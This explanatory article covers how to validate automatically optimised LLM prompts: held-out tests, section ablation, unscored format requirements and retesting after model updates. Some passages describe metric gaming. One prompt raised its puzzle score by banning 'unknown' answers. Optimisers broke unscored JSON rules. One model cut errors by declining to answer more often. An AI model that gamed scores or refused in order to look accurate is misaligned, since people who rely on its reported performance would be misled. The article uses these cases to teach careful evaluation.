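Teams should test an optimised prompt on new examples before relying on it, because it may have outscored the other candidates partly by luck. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) used one set of examples to revise prompts, a second to choose between them and a third only for the final test. In the 17 runs that produced a new prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the second set and 5.2 points on the third. Twelve of these prompts improved accuracy on the second set, but three of the twelve reduced it on the third.

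The team should also compare the results question by question. On a legal task with 49 test questions, a new prompt for GPT-4o-mini corrected eight wrong answers and made nine correct ones wrong. The total number of correct answers fell by only one, although more than a third of the results had changed. Running the old prompt twice would show how much of this change is random variation.

New examples from the same source may be too similar to the ones used to optimise the prompt. *TextReg* (2026) points out that an optimised prompt can keep working on these new examples but do worse on harder versions or related tasks. The final test should therefore include some examples from other sources.

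### Deleting and rewording parts of the prompt

A good score on new examples does not show why a prompt works. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) examines a long prompt that did very well on a set of logic puzzles. The researchers split it into eight sections and tested each one alone, then the rest of the prompt without it. One section strongly instructed the model never to answer "unknown". This was bad advice, but it raised the score because "unknown" was rarely the right answer in these puzzles. A later version with more accurate advice did worse, because the model often gave up early and answered "unknown".

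Testing the prompt on new puzzles with the same mix of answers would not have revealed this problem. The prompt would fail on a set of puzzles where "unknown" was often the correct answer, and reading or deleting its sections can reveal this in advance.

Hua and colleagues' results suggest that rewording a prompt should usually have little effect on average accuracy. So if an optimised prompt loses most of its advantage when someone rewords it without changing its meaning, the advantage probably depends on particular tokens or on the layout. Nobody can run this test on a gibberish prompt, because nobody knows which meaning to preserve.

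### Checking what the score leaves out

Prompts often contain requirements that the optimiser's score does not measure. Han and Kim (2026) studied such requirements in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, using three optimisers that rewrite prompts with a language model. One task was HotpotQA, where each question requires combining facts from several paragraphs. The initial prompt required the output to be only a single JSON object (a standard format that programs can read) containing a short answer and the titles of the supporting paragraphs. The optimisers were rewarded only for correct answers.

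Accuracy rose sharply, but the share of responses with missing or invalid citations also rose, by 11 to 42 percentage points. Han and Kim then found that the new prompts made Claude Haiku 4.5, the task model, write out its reasoning before the JSON object. The experiment capped responses at 200 tokens, so many ended before the object appeared and were counted as having no citations. The table shows the results after they raised the limit to 1,024 tokens.

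| Prompt | Correct, limit 200 | Unreadable, limit 200 | Correct, limit 1,024 | Reasoning before the object, limit 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 19.3% | 0.7% | 19.3% | 2.7% |
| GEPA | 53.6% | 27.5% | 62.2% | 38.9% |
| MIPROv2 | 40.6% | 47.0% | 63.9% | 62.2% |
| TextGrad | 51.7% | 13.9% | 54.9% | 25.7% |

With the higher limit, every response was readable and the citations were slightly better than with the initial prompt. However, the optimisers had made the model less likely to follow the instruction to write only JSON, which matters much more to some programs than to others. The initial prompt did not reliably enforce this instruction either, because the model usually put formatting marks around the JSON object.

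In 61 of 63 cases, the key phrase of a requirement was still in the optimised prompt, but in 27 of those 61 the model broke the requirement more often than before. Someone who checked only the prompt would have missed this. The team therefore needs to measure whether the output meets each requirement, under the same limits that will apply in real use.

### Testing again when the model changes

An optimised prompt that passes all these checks on one model may perform differently on another. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, moving a prompt to another model raised accuracy in 31 of 49 cases, lowered it in 16 and made no difference in two.

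An update to the same model can have a similar effect. Mitra and Mahmud cite a 2024 study by Ma and colleagues, who used models hosted by other companies to detect toxic text. After updates, 10.9% of individual predictions got worse. In 87.9% of the cases where overall accuracy improved, some predictions that had been right became wrong.

*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a routine for moving prompts to a new model. The team runs a fixed set of tests on the new model, revises the prompts that fail and repeats the tests until they all pass. It then checks that its existing work still runs, and adds tests for anything that breaks. At the company Tursio, the first move to a new model took a couple of months, and this routine cut the time to a couple of weeks.

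Retesting does not always lead to a new prompt. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) reports an attempt to adapt a prompt from Claude 3 Haiku to Nova 2 Lite. Neither manual nor automatic changes clearly improved the prompt. With some automatically adapted versions, the model made fewer errors on the team's basic test because it declined to answer more often, but its accuracy on HotpotQA fell.

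### Prompting as a way to study models

Tests like these can also reveal things about the model itself. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) argues that prompting is a legitimate way to study language models, much as behavioural experiments are for animals. It distinguishes prompt engineering, which looks for prompts that work, from prompt science, which varies prompts to test a falsifiable claim.

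Researchers found that a model could decode ciphers that replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, but had trouble writing in them. It did much better with shifts that are common on the internet, such as 13, than with other shifts. The researchers learned this by changing only the prompts, and it suggests that the skill depends on what was in the training text.

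Critics object that small changes to a prompt can alter the result, and that a finding may not hold for other models. Holtzman and Tan reply that this sensitivity makes prompts harder to use but more informative to study, because each unexpected change shows that some detail affects the model's output. They propose testing findings on other models, since one that holds across many is more likely to be fundamental. These are good replies when the claim is about behaviour. The method worked in the dispute over formatting, where Hua and colleagues changed how answers were scored and showed that part of an apparent weakness came from the way it was measured.

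Holtzman and Tan's definition of prompting covers only natural language, so it excludes gibberish prompts, but these prompts still limit what a prompting experiment can show. A readable prompt's success does not establish that the model understood it as a person would, because evil twins lead to nearly the same outputs without a readable request. Success on several models does not establish this either, because some evil twins also work on several models.

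Holtzman and Tan name human presumption as the main source of error. In their example, a comma looks meaningless to a person, but the model has learned to associate it with correct answers. The same caution applies to their example of a testable claim, that adding "let's think step by step" improves accuracy in maths. Even if this is true, it doesn't explain why the phrase helps. The model may treat the phrase as a request to reason, or the phrase may just lead to longer answers, which give the model more computation. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing the phrase with an unrelated one that produces answers of the same length.

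A prompt is easier to interpret when there is something independent to check it against. In Biddulph and Carroll's experiments on sycophancy, GEPA's prompts often included an instruction to refer sceptical users to mental health professionals. The reward for those users included a point for suggesting that they talk to a human, so in this case the wording correctly reflected what the reward encouraged.
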